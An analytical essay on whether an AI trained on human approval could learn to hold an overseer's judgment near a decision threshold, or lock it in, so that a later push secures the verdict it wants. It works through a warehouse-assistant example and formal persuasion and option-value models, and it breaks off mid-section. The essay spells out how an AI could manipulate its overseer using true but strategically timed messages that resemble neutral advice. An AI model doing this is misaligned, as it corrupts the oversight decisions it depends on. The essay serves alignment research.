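# Keeping human judgment near indifference as a strategy an AI optimizer might learn

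## What would it mean for an AI to keep a person undecided?

An AI system whose success depends on people's decisions has a reason to influence those decisions. It might gain by keeping people undecided, although the more common worry is that it would push them toward a particular view. Suppose someone will make a decision later, and it is not yet clear whether a yes or a no would serve the system better. If that person stays nearly indifferent, a small push at the right moment will produce either answer. This is a hypothesis about what such a system could learn or work out. No published study appears to show a trained or deployed system doing it.

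For example, a company might plan its deliveries with an AI assistant that its developers score on how quickly parcels arrive. Next month the warehouse manager must accept or reject a new carrier, and the assistant cannot make the switch without the manager's signature. A trial of the new carrier ends a few days before the decision. Accepting the carrier will raise the assistant's score if the trial goes well, and rejecting it will if the trial goes badly. Saying that the assistant "wants" a verdict means only that the verdict would raise its score. The manager cares about speed too, but also about price and the old carrier's drivers, so the trial figures alone will not settle the decision.

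Suppose the manager's leaning toward the new carrier is 70 today on a scale from 0 to 100, where the answer changes from no to yes at 50. The assistant could argue hard for the new carrier and raise the leaning to 90. If the trial then failed, it would have only a few days to bring the leaning down 40 points, against its own arguments. It could also stay out of the matter until the figures arrive. Or it could keep the leaning around 50 until the trial ends, using messages that may all be true. It might mention a complaint about the new carrier's invoices this week, then forward a favourable review next week if the manager has cooled too far. One well-chosen email would then be enough to tip the answer either way.

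The 50 mark is the manager's decision threshold, the point at which a verdict changes from no to yes. A person whose judgment is close to the threshold is near indifference. The holding strategy keeps a judgment there so that a small push will move it either way later. The opposite strategy, lock-in, moves a judgment so far from the threshold that changing it back takes more effort than it is worth.

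### How approval becomes a target

The manager is the assistant's overseer, the person who decides what it may do. The signature is one form of approval, which here means any human verdict that brings reward to a system, such as a rating, a click, a vote or a permission.

Developers often build such verdicts into a system through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work* gives the example of a chess machine that receives a positive number for winning and a negative one for losing, and training reinforces or penalizes its moves accordingly. A chatbot's answers are the equivalent of those moves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company has a model write responses to a prompt, rates them using a mix of reward signals, and makes the highly rated ones more likely. In April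 2025 OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Within days it withdrew the updated model, which had become noticeably flattering, and it thinks the new signal probably contributed.

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trains its coding model Composer on its users' reactions as they work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours.

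An AI system needs permission to act, even when nobody converts that permission into reward. Some of these decisions are more open than others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of requests to run individual commands but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Where people approve requests out of habit, a system has little need to persuade them. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default for individual commands on most of its subscription tiers.

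### The next verdict and the ones after it

Training on approval does not by itself give a system any reason to prepare the manager's state of mind for next month. That depends on the horizon, meaning how far into the future the rewards that a system optimizes extend. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set out the contrast. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that maximizes

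r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Myopic optimization keeps only r₀, which amounts to setting γ to zero. An ordinary system, they prove, has an incentive to control all the states and rewards that come later, while a system trained by their myopic method has an incentive to control only the present ones. "Incentive" has a narrow meaning in this proof: the system would score higher if it could set the thing directly. Whether it can do so, or ever learns to, is a separate matter. But the manager's leaning next month is one of those later states, and with γ at zero, effort spent on it today earns nothing.

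A small change in horizon can reverse the best policy. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser that earns approval in every round and can either answer as helpfully as possible or send a message that makes the user more reliant on it. In the worked example, a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises later approval by 0.01 per round, with a discount factor γ of 0.95. Over a session of 15 rounds, the later gains from the first such message come to about 0.097, so the adviser does better to answer helpfully. Over 16 rounds they come to about 0.102, so it does better to build reliance. Making someone deferential differs from keeping them undecided, but both strategies give up approval now to make later verdicts easier to get.

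Companies have reasons to lengthen the horizon. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) write the ideal objective for Pinterest's recommendations as a discounted sum like the one above, where the reward is whether the user returns within a set time. Return visits are sparse, late and hard to trace to any one recommendation, so the deployed models learn from stand-ins that appear sooner, such as saves and downloads later in the same session. The stated aim is long-term retention, but much of the training signal comes from a single visit.

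The same pull is visible at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback and says the company will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. By that time, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, daily or weekly return rates had already become an important measure for the product team. A longer horizon may well be a sensible remedy for flattery, but it is also one of the things the holding strategy needs.

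### Flattery, advocacy and honest balance

A flattering assistant would find that the manager leans toward yes and agree, so the person influences the system. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) measures this influence in eight current models and finds that when a user simply repeats a suggested answer, the models adopt it 15% of the time. With the holding strategy, the system influences the person. The assistant may get lower ratings in the short run, because the manager keeps hearing doubts about a favoured plan.

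Persuasion toward a fixed view can look neutral. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told an AI agent to appear neutral while steering people toward a hidden option. The instructions promised the agent 100 points if the user ended up preferring that option, nothing if the user preferred the best one, and 50 for either of the other two. The agent's target was set before the conversation began, so it gained nothing by keeping the user undecided.

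Honest neutrality is harder to distinguish from the holding strategy. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) includes a comparison condition in which the assistant is told to give balanced pros and cons, avoid pushing, and let the user decide. On any one afternoon, the delivery assistant might write the same message under that instruction as under the holding strategy. The difference appears when the manager begins to settle on an answer. A neutral adviser lets that happen, whereas an assistant holding the manager near 50 argues for the other side, then stops giving balanced advice once the trial figures are in.

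For the same reason, the strategy may leave little visible change in the person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, measured against how those preferences would have developed under a reference policy. Without such a baseline, a manager kept at 50 for a month looks the same as one nobody has influenced.

Earlier writing on manipulation mostly describes end states other than indecision. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) shows that a system that maximizes clicks may gain by changing its users' opinions, provided that content affects opinions and opinions affect clicks. The worry is that the system makes people more predictable, whereas a person near indifference is hard to predict for anyone who does not control the final influence on their decision. An Alignment Forum post,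 *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, considers an AI tasked with satisfying human preferences and suggests that it might turn people into fanatics for some convenient goal, or into yes-men who agree to whatever it proposes.

The fanatic is a case of lock-in. The yes-man is a more awkward comparison. A manager who signs anything gives the assistant as much freedom as an undecided manager does, and that freedom is more secure, because a colleague or a newspaper article can persuade an undecided manager to take a side. A system that can build up deference, as in Oberman's model, might not need to keep anyone in doubt.

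### One undecided person and a divided group

The manager is one person whose judgment is near the threshold. Suppose instead that a board of 101 members decides by majority, with 51 certain they favour the new carrier and 50 certain they oppose it. No member is near indifference, but the board is almost evenly split, and one changed vote would reverse its decision.

A small change in the total tips the outcome in both cases. A minor consideration is enough to sway the manager, but to swing the board, the assistant has to change a firm believer's mind or keep two supporters away from the meeting. The manager also stays undecided only while the doubts last, whereas a board of convinced members stays divided without help, and an outsider could even preserve the division by making both sides more certain. On a board of 101 undecided members, one message to everybody might swing the vote from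 nearly all yes to nearly all no. Totals alone do not distinguish these situations. For example, the users who reject 39% of plans in Anthropic's figures may waver over each plan, or they may be quite sure which plans are bad.

The closest formal statement of the idea concerns a divided public. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a political elite that needs a majority but cannot foresee which policy it will favour, so it gains by keeping public support near one half as insurance. In the model, persuasion costs more as more of the public changes sides, and the strength of people's beliefs is not included. The persuaders are people using AI, not AI systems seeking approval. Applying the result to the assistant and its manager is therefore an inference in two steps, from an elite to a trained system and from a divided public to one hesitant person.

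Cursor has reported behaviour in training that superficially resembles keeping a person undecided. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The company noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. Composer had learned to avoid penalties for its own work, but nothing in the account by Jackson and colleagues suggests that it kept its users undecided.

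### What the argument needs

The assistant will gain by keeping the manager undecided, and end up doing so, only if four conditions hold. Its future aim must be uncertain, pushing the manager must have some downside, the assistant must be able to pick up the incentive through training or reasoning, and people must be able to stay undecided.

Uncertainty about which verdict to aim for is less common than it may seem. A system rewarded only for a thumbs-up always aims for one, and the easiest way to get it is to propose whatever the person already likes. The delivery assistant is different because its score depends on parcels, and the manager's signature only helps it raise that score. The argument therefore applies best where a system needs approval as a means to something else and the facts that determine which verdict is useful arrive late.

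The second requirement concerns persuasion cost, which is the effort, money or reward the persuader gives up to move a judgment by a given amount. If the assistant could change the manager's mind on the last day at no cost, preparation would save nothing. But the existence of a cost doesn't by itself make early work worthwhile. Moving the manager from 70 to 50 today requires a 20-point push for certain, and it saves a 20-point push that would be needed only if the trial fails. If every point costs the same, waiting costs less on average. Early work can be worthwhile if large pushes cost disproportionately more than small ones, which Kunievsky assumes, or if the manager's view would harden when left alone.

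To learn this strategy from reward, an AI needs a training horizon that runs from the first doubt it raises to the person's final sign-off, and enough such episodes for the reward to shape its behavior. Composer's training would make that difficult. Its users usually give feedback within an hour of an edit, and Cursor may replace the model many times in a month, so the version that raised a doubt would seldom be the one rewarded for it. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to come later and less often as agents take on longer tasks. A capable system might also work out the strategy by reasoning about its goal, without having practised it.

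One recent result suggests that it may be hard to keep people undecided. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports that participants' measured certainty about their decisions rose after conversations with a reflection chatbot, though its designers had expected the conversations to open those decisions up. Only 115 of 6,491 participant turns revised an earlier position. However, the chatbot kept asking for decisions, which a system trying to keep people undecided would presumably avoid, and 15.3% of the replies to those requests still contained no decision. The trial did not test whether a chatbot that worked against commitment could keep someone undecided for a month.

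## Why might it pay to hold opinion at the point where a decision turns?

An assistant that keeps the manager undecided spends effort now, and may get lower ratings, for an option it may never use. The benefit is option value, the value of being able to choose later, when more is known. Economists developed the idea for decisions about land and investment, and their work shows when keeping a choice open is worth the sacrifice. Kunievsky's model applies similar reasoning to public opinion.

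### Option value in economics

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can justify restricting it. The economist Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later gave a simple version of the argument. Someone must decide whether to preserve or develop a tract of land, now and again in a second period. Development is permanent. Nobody knows today which use will be worth more in the second period, but everyone will know when that period begins.

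Suppose that a valley will turn out, with equal probability, to be worth 100 developed and nothing preserved, or nothing developed and 100 preserved. An owner who settles the valley's future today gets 50 on average. An owner who leaves it alone and then picks the better use gets 100. The difference of 50 is the option value:

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Here D and P are the later benefits of development and preservation, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, and the second is the best average result of choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, because someone who chooses late can still make the choice they would have made early. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion.

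A positive option value doesn't always make waiting the better choice. If developing the valley today also brought an immediate benefit of 40, an owner who ignored the chance to learn would develop. An owner who took that chance into account would wait, because 40 + 50 is less than 100. With an immediate benefit of 60, both would develop.

The option has value only if the best choice depends on facts that are still uncertain. If development were better whatever the facts turned out to be, the two terms of the formula would be equal. A system rewarded only for a thumbs-up is in this position. The decision-maker must also learn those facts while there is still time to act on them. Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and that the information has value only because the decision-maker is still free to use it. The OECD's account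 of the concept adds irreversibility to uncertainty and learning. If the owner could turn a developed valley back into wilderness at no cost, they would have no reason to wait.

How much the owner expects to learn matters too. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, relate the value of flexibility to how much information someone expects to receive. In the warehouse example, the assistant would have little reason to keep the manager's decision open if the trial was unlikely to show whether the new carrier was faster.

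Economists have measured option value in two ways, one following Arrow, Fisher and Henry, and the other following Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on when firms should invest. Fisher argues that the two are formally equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. When the decision is whether to preserve land, the first is the value of learning, given that the land has been preserved, and the second is the net value of preserving it. A persuader should care about the net value, because bringing someone close to indifference can itself take a lot of resources.

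Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies how people choose between sets of options. A diner who will eat only one dish might still prefer a restaurant that serves fish and steak to one that serves only fish or only steak. Someone sure of wanting steak would gain nothing from the longer menu. Kreps proves that preferences of this kind can be represented as if the person were uncertain about their own future tastes. The theorem concerns patterns of choice, so it doesn't require conscious planning. A manager whose leaning is 50 offers the assistant both dishes, while one at 90 offers something close to a menu with one dish.

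Financial options show a similar peak. An option's time value is the part of its worth beyond what it would pay if it expired now. According to CME Group's *Value of an Option*, time value is greatest when the market price equals the strike price, the price at which the holder may buy or sell.

The owner of the valley has only two choices, but a persuader also decides how far to push. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that the original results covered all-or-nothing choices and linear benefits. For choices of degree, it asks whether someone who expects better information will stay at least as close to the most flexible option as someone who doesn't. Earlier economists had found cases where this fails, but Narain and colleagues argue that the real exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. Even so,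 whether a persuader should move opinion toward the threshold depends on how much effort persuasion takes and how much the persuader gains from the verdict.

### A model with one persuader

In Kunievsky's model, a share p of the public supports policy 1 and the rest support policy 0. Each period begins with a random state s, which is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, independent of earlier periods. The persuader learns the state and can then move public support from p to a new level p′, at a cost c(p′ − p). The majority decides the policy, and if support is exactly ½, the persuader chooses. The persuader receives a benefit H if the policy's number matches the state, and nothing otherwise.

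The cost is zero if support doesn't change, the same for equal moves in either direction, and strictly convex, so each additional bit of movement costs more than the last. The level of support the persuader leaves behind is the starting point for the next period, whose rewards count β times as much as today's, where β is the discount factor written as γ earlier.

Kunievsky notes that the persuader might be a benevolent government whose public is slow to catch up with new facts, or a group enriching itself at everyone else's expense. Both would face the same incentive.

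Consider the last of two periods first, since there is no future left to prepare for. If the majority already favours the right policy, the persuader does nothing. Otherwise the cheapest way to win is to move support to ½ and no further, because a larger majority pays no more. This is worth doing only if the cost is no greater than H. The longest move worth paying for is therefore

Δ = c⁻¹(H)

which is the distance at which the cost equals the payoff. If support is on the wrong side and more than Δ from ½, the persuader accepts the loss.

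Now go back to the first period. Suppose the persuader leaves support at some p′ that is above ½ by no more than Δ. With probability π the next state will be 1, and the existing majority will deliver H for nothing. With probability 1 − π the next state will be 0, and the persuader will have to pay to bring support down to ½. The expected value of the second period is therefore

H − (1 − π) · c(p′ − ½)

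which is highest when p′ is ½. Below ½ the same reasoning applies with π in place of 1 − π. If support is above ½ by more than Δ, the persuader will not try to reverse it, and the expected value is only πH.

In the first period, the persuader weighs this future value, multiplied by β, against the cost of shifting support now. Kunievsky proves that the best choice is to leave support where it is, move it part of the way toward ½, or move it exactly to ½.

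Suppose, for example, that H = 1, c(x) = 10x², β = 0.9 and π = 0.5. Support for policy 1 is 0.70 and today's state is 1, so the persuader already has the majority it needs. Δ is about 0.316, so if the state changed next period, lowering support from 0.70 to ½ would be worth the cost. With no persuasion costs, the two periods together would be worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

| Support left behind | Cost today | Expected cost next period, discounted | Total value |
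|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.180 | 1.720 |
| 0.638 | 0.0385 | 0.0856 | 1.776 |
| 0.50 | 0.400 | 0 | 1.500 |

The persuader does best by spending 0.039 today to reduce its own majority from 70% to 63.8%. The smaller majority passes the policy just as surely, and it reduces the cost of a possible reversal from 0.40 to 0.19. The discounted expected saving is 0.094. After subtracting today's spending, the net value of keeping its options open is 0.056.

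Going all the way to ½ is worse than doing nothing. The first small step is cheap and removes the most expensive part of a later push, but further steps become dearer and save less. When the cost is quadratic, as here, the best stopping point follows a simple rule, provided that support starts close enough to ½ for a move to be worthwhile:

distance left = starting distance ÷ (1 + β(1 − π))

In the example, 0.2 divided by 1.45 gives 0.138. If β is zero, the persuader doesn't move support, so the result depends on the long horizon discussed earlier. It also depends on how likely the state is to change. If the chance that the next state will be 0 falls from one half to one tenth, the persuader moves support only from 0.70 to 0.683. If that chance rises to nine tenths, the persuader moves support to 0.610. Kunievsky finds the same pattern in solutions computed over a long horizon, where the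 pull toward ½ is stronger when today's state is unusual and the persuader expects it to end.

Based on these numbers, the warehouse example seems to need a correction. Suppose p is the manager's leaning toward the new carrier instead of a share of the public, and the trial has an even chance of success. There is no decision to win today, so each total in the table falls by 1, but their order stays the same. The assistant would do best to lower the leaning from 70 to about 64. Staying out would be second best, and bringing the manager straight to 50 would be worst. Keeping a judgment exactly at its threshold would be the best strategy only if the chance of reversal were higher or there were more than two periods.

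A persuader may move support to ½ purely for today's payoff. If today's state in the example were 0, a 70% majority would be against the persuader. Moving support to ½ would cost 0.40 and bring in 1 immediately, so the persuader would do it even if it cared nothing about the future. From 0.85, the same move costs 1.225, which is more than today's payoff, so a short-sighted persuader would leave support alone. One that values the future would still move it to ½, because doing so is worth 0.675 in total, against 0.45 for leaving support alone. It makes the move partly to get today's policy and partly to be in a better position tomorrow.

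### Many periods

Two periods might give a misleading result, because the persuader knows exactly when the game ends. Kunievsky therefore lets it continue forever. If V₀(p) and V₁(p) are the values of starting a period with support p in state 0 or state 1, then

Vₛ(p) = max over p′ of { payoff(p′, s) − c(p′ − p) + β[πV₁(p′) + (1 − π)V₀(p′)] }

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a position in terms of the best move from it and the value of the position that follows. The value functions appear on both sides, so the proof starts with a guess that both rise as p approaches ½ from either side. A persuader with those values would never push support past ½, because stopping there costs less, secures today's policy and leaves an equally good or better position for tomorrow. It would never push support away from ½ either. Kunievsky shows that putting such a guess into the right-hand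 side produces new value functions that also peak at ½. Repeating the calculation brings any starting guess closer to a single solution, so the true value functions must have the same shape.

The optimal new level of support is therefore always between the current level and ½, inclusive. Once support reaches ½, the persuader leaves it there permanently.

This is weaker than predicting that every public will end up evenly split. A persuader that never moves opinion away from ½ may also leave it where it is. In Kunievsky's computed examples, which use quadratic costs, a persuader facing high costs leaves most starting points essentially unchanged. At β = 0.5, the persuader also changes opinion little, except where support is on the wrong side and the policy is worth winning now. The persuader acts from a wider range of starting points when it is more patient or the stakes are higher.

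Extending the earlier example indefinitely illustrates how quickly support reaches ½, though these figures are a separate calculation and do not appear in Kunievsky's paper. While the state remains 1, the persuader lowers support from 0.70 to 0.623, then 0.576, then 0.547. The first time the state is 0, the persuader moves support straight to ½. If the two states are equally likely, that happens within two periods on average. From then on, the persuader gets whichever policy it wants in every period without having to shift opinion again.

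The last part depends on opinion staying where the persuader leaves it. If the assistant had to answer each new argument with a fresh doubt, holding the manager at 50 would take continued effort, which the model does not include.

### Whether cheaper persuasion speeds up the drift

Kunievsky argues that AI will make persuasion cheaper, so persuaders will move society toward an even split more quickly. The formal version, Claim 3, compares two cost functions, one of which makes every additional bit of movement more expensive. It states that in a single step, the persuader with the higher costs never moves support further toward ½ than the other persuader does.

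The printed proof has a gap. It assumes, for contradiction, that the persuader with higher costs moves further. Each persuader must prefer its own choice to the other's, which gives two inequalities. The proof adds them and cancels everything except the costs of moving today, which leaves a contradiction. But the cancelled terms include the future values V₀ and V₁, which also depend on the cost function. Someone who expects persuasion to cost less next year has less reason to prepare for it now. The cancellation is valid if the future values are the same in both cases, as when costs fall only for today, but not if costs fall permanently, as they would with better technology.

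The following checks of the claim are also not from the paper. Take the two-period case again, with costs of kx², where k sets how expensive persuasion is. A persuader with a majority wants to minimise today's cost plus the expected discounted cost of a reversal:

k(p − p′)² + β(1 − π)k(p′ − ½)²

The best p′ doesn't depend on k, because k multiplies both today's persuasion cost and next period's. Halving k in both periods reduces the cost of preparing now and the cost of a late reversal by the same proportion. Starting from 0.70, the persuader therefore moves support to 0.638 whether k is 10 or 5. If k falls from 10 to 5 only today, the persuader moves support to 0.605. If it falls only next period, the persuader moves support to 0.663.

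The price does affect whether the persuader acts at all. The table keeps the other numbers from the example and varies only k.

| k | Best move from 0.70 | Gain over staying | Highest starting support that the persuader would lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | to 0.638 | 0.006 | 1.00 |
| 10 | to 0.638 | 0.056 | 0.88 |
| 25 | to 0.638 | 0.140 | 0.74 |
| 40 | none | 0 | 0.69 |

Lowering the cost of persuasion brings more starting points within the persuader's reach, which agrees with Kunievsky's computed examples. It doesn't make the persuader move a public that was already within reach any further. When k is 5 or less, the persuader would move even a unanimous public part of the way toward disagreement.

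The third column suggests the opposite. Preparation is worth most at k = 25, where the penalty for a reversal from 0.70 would equal its reward. At k = 1 it is worth almost nothing, because the penalty for a late reversal would be only 0.04. In this model, a system that could change people's minds very easily would still have a reason to prepare, but one so small that any minor drawback could outweigh it.

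Other cost functions can reverse Claim 3. For example, c(x) = x² + 100x⁴ has a higher marginal cost than c(x) = x². Yet starting from 0.70 in the two-period case, the persuader moves support by 0.083 with the higher-cost function and by 0.062 with the lower-cost one. The reversal also occurs in the infinite-horizon version, where the steps are 0.086 and 0.077. The fourth-power term makes large moves especially costly. Moving support from 0.70 to ½ in one step costs 0.20 with that term and 0.04 without it, so the persuader has more reason to cover part of the distance early.

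This doesn't affect the result that optimal moves never lead away from ½, because the proof uses only one cost function at a time. The forecast that improving technology will accelerate the drift is doubtful, because it depends on how the cost of large pushes falls compared with the cost of small ones.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the cost of persuasion depends only on how much of the public changes sides, so moving support from 0.70 to 0.64 costs the same as moving it from 0.56 to 0.50. Keeping opinion near ½ is therefore an advantage only because fewer people have to change sides to reverse the decision. Undecided people are no easier to influence in the model. If they are in reality, which the evidence discussed later addresses, that would be an additional advantage.

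The argument depends mostly on the assumption that large shifts in opinion take disproportionately more effort than small ones. Kunievsky justifies this by saying that a few people are much easier to persuade than a whole society. The case of one manager would need a different justification, perhaps that a sudden reversal looks suspicious or that a person can absorb only so much argument in a day.

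The result also depends on the assumption that the persuader gets only one move between learning the state and the decision. In the example, lowering support from 0.70 to ½ in a single push costs 0.40. Two pushes of 0.10 would cost 0.20 in total, and ten pushes of 0.02 would cost 0.04. If the persuader had time to spread its effort like this after learning the state, it would gain little from starting early. An early start matters more when the decision comes soon after the persuader learns the state, as it does in the warehouse.

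Several of the rewards are simpler than real ones. A 51% majority earns the same reward as a 99% majority, so the persuader can weaken its support without immediate loss. An AI system whose reward rises with the strength of people's approval would lose some reward by doing this. The persuader also bears none of the damage that division causes, although Kunievsky acknowledges that polarization can erode social cohesion and increase the risk of political violence. A persuader that was also harmed by division would have less reason to keep the public evenly split as insurance.

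In the single-persuader model, nobody else tries to influence the public. A rival could exploit an even split just as easily, so a persuader who faces one can do better by pushing opinion out of the rival's reach.

The last two assumptions are that support lands exactly where the persuader aims and that a tie counts as a win. They matter little at 0.638, where there is a margin for error, but a great deal at ½, where the persuader relies on being able to choose either policy without further effort. If a stray news story moved support from 0.50 to 0.49 just before the vote, a persuader that wanted policy 1 would lose.

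## When does it pay to push opinion away from that point instead?

A lone persuader can safely leave opinion near the decision threshold because nobody else will move it. In Kunievsky's second model, two rival elites, A and B, take turns in power, and only the one in power can shift public support. A wants the policy to match the state, as the lone persuader did, while B wants the opposite policy in every state. Both face the same persuasion costs, and a tie still goes to whoever is in power.

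### A rival with the next move

In the two-period version, A sees the first state and sets the level of support. B then sees the second state and responds as the lone persuader did in its last period. B overturns an opposing majority only if support is within Δ of ½, where Δ is again the largest shift in support worth making.

If A leaves support inside that range, B gets its way in either state and A gets nothing. Outside the range, B leaves the majority alone, so A wins whenever the next state suits it. Kunievsky shows that A needs to compare only four choices: leave support where it is, move it to ½, or move it to one of two "semi-lock" points, ½ + Δ and ½ − Δ, which are just far enough from ½ to deter B.

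The lone persuader's example illustrates the difference, with H = 1, c(x) = 10x², β = 0.9, π = 0.5, support for policy 1 at 0.70 and today's state equal to 1.

| Support A leaves behind | Reward today | Cost today | Expected reward next period, discounted | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (no change) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 0.816 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.450 | 1.315 |
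| 0.184 | 0 | 2.665 | 0.450 | −2.215 |

From the same starting point, the lone persuader lowered its majority to 0.638, but with B waiting, A raises it to 0.816. The larger majority is worth its cost if the chance that A will want policy 1 again is above about 15%.

A rival doesn't always lead to lock-in. If today's state were 0, the 70% majority would be against A. A would then do best to move support to ½, getting its way on today's policy and conceding the next one, for a total of 0.60. Locking in the opposing majority would give A only 0.315.

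The result also depends on how thoroughly B opposes A. In the warehouse, the old carrier's sales representative wants the manager to say no whatever the trial shows, and the assistant also wants a no if the trial fails. If B is replaced by a rival like the sales representative, who always wants policy 0, a separate calculation with the same numbers gives 1.45 for leaving support at 0.70 and 1.315 for lock-in. Lock-in is better only if the chance that A will want policy 1 is above about 57%.

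An older model of vote buying gives another reason to build a large majority. Groseclose and Snyder (1996) showed in *Buying Supermajorities* that a lobby may pay less for a large majority than for a bare one if its opponent gets a last chance to buy votes back. Suppose seven legislators have no leaning of their own but keep the status quo unless someone pays them, and the opponent will spend up to 1. If the first lobby buys four votes, the opponent needs to win back only one, so the lobby must pay 1 for each, or 4 in total. If it buys all seven, the opponent needs to win back four, so the lobby can pay ¼ for each, or 1.75 in total.

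In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, Fehrler and Schneider (2019) had people play the lobbies, with computer-programmed legislators. Participants who moved first did buy supermajorities, although the number and size of their bribes often differed from the theory's exact predictions. The theory fitted less well when both lobbies moved at once, which is probably closer to how people compete for a manager's attention.

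Lock-in also has to last until the decision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that five to ten months later, the effect of AI persuasion was much smaller but still detectable, while the effect of human persuasion was no longer detectable. A persuader that expected such fading would have to push opinion further from indifference at the start or repeat its arguments.

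### When persuasion is too cheap for lock-in

Kunievsky also computes the game over 600 periods, with quadratic costs and strategies that depend only on current support and the current state. When persuasion costs are high, support doesn't change across wide ranges, including near consensus, because neither side finds it worthwhile to overturn a large majority. At the cost used above and with even odds, the side in power more often pushes toward consensus if the majority agrees with it, and toward an even split if the majority disagrees.

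When persuasion takes very few resources for both sides, support returns to ½. No majority is then large enough to deter the rival, so each side prefers a public it can easily move on its next turn.

The less it costs to move opinion, the larger the majority needed to be safe from the rival. In the two-period formula, with costs of kx² and a reward of 1, Δ is 1/√k. A majority of 82% is safe when k is 10, but it takes 95% when k is 5 and unanimity when k is 4. Below 4, the rival gains by overturning even a unanimous public. Higher stakes also make a majority less safe, because the rival will do more to win. Kunievsky finds that higher stakes generally strengthen the push toward an even split.

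As persuasion gets cheaper, lock-in could therefore become more extreme at first and then impossible. Once it is impossible, the public ends up evenly split, as it might under a lone persuader, but neither side can rely on getting the policy it wants next time.

### An aim known in advance

The assistant has nothing to insure against if it already knows which verdict it will want. In the lone persuader's two-period problem, the gain from preparing for a reversal is

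gain = k · d² · (βq)² ÷ (1 + βq)

where d is the starting distance from ½ and q is the chance that the persuader will want the other policy next time. The formula, derived here from the quadratic example, applies when a late reversal would still be worth paying for. Starting from 0.70 with k at 10, the gain is 0.056 when q is one half, 0.003 when q is one tenth and zero when q is zero. It falls faster than q because a less likely reversal also justifies a smaller preparatory move.

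A more capable system may therefore not be more likely to adopt the holding strategy. Greater skill at persuasion would make it easier to keep people undecided, but the system has less reason to do so if it can also forecast well. If the delivery assistant could predict the trial's result from the first week of parcels, it would know which way to argue and would have little reason to keep the manager undecided.

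However, knowing the aim isn't enough to make lock-in worthwhile. A lone persuader with a fixed aim and a secure majority can do nothing, since enlarging the majority is worthwhile only if something threatens it. With B as the rival, the value of moving opinion to 0.816 rises from 1.315 to 1.675 when the chance that A will want policy 1 again rises from 50% to 90%.

### Judgments that wobble

In the earlier model, a persuader can set support exactly where it wants and wins ties. Suppose instead that support at the moment of decision differs from the intended level by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A persuader that wants policy 1 and aims for support of 0.50 wins only half the time. At 0.55 it wins 84% of the time, and at 0.60 it wins 98%. If it needs a favourable verdict in every period, it does better to keep support somewhat above the threshold, even though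 reversing opinion later will then take more persuasion.

People's ratings of chatbot answers appear to vary more than this. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of pairs. One person scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100.

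If each score wobbled independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, only about 3% of pairs would differ by 15 or more. A 20% rate implies a standard deviation of about 8, and a 98% chance of a yes would then require a leaning of about 67, well away from the threshold. But a rating of a chatbot's answer may be less stable than a manager's view of a carrier. In a large electorate, wobbles in individual judgments partly cancel out.

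Weak preferences may be especially unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better".

In the warehouse, unlike in the repeated game, no verdict is due until the trial ends, so the manager can waver for weeks without the assistant losing anything. The wavering matters on the last day, when the assistant must push the manager's leaning far enough past 50 to leave a margin for error.

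A separate calculation keeps the earlier costs but adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points on the day of the decision. From 50, the best final push takes the leaning about 9 points past the threshold, costs 0.076 and succeeds 96% of the time. From 70, after a failed trial, the best push ends at about 45, costs 0.62 and succeeds 83% of the time. Starting near the threshold is therefore more valuable than it was without noise. The best early move now lowers the leaning from 70 to 62 instead of 64, and the gain over staying out rises from 0.056 to 0.089.

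### Rewards that rise with enthusiasm

Unlike a signature, a satisfaction score rises with the manager's enthusiasm, so each lukewarm day would cost the assistant some reward.

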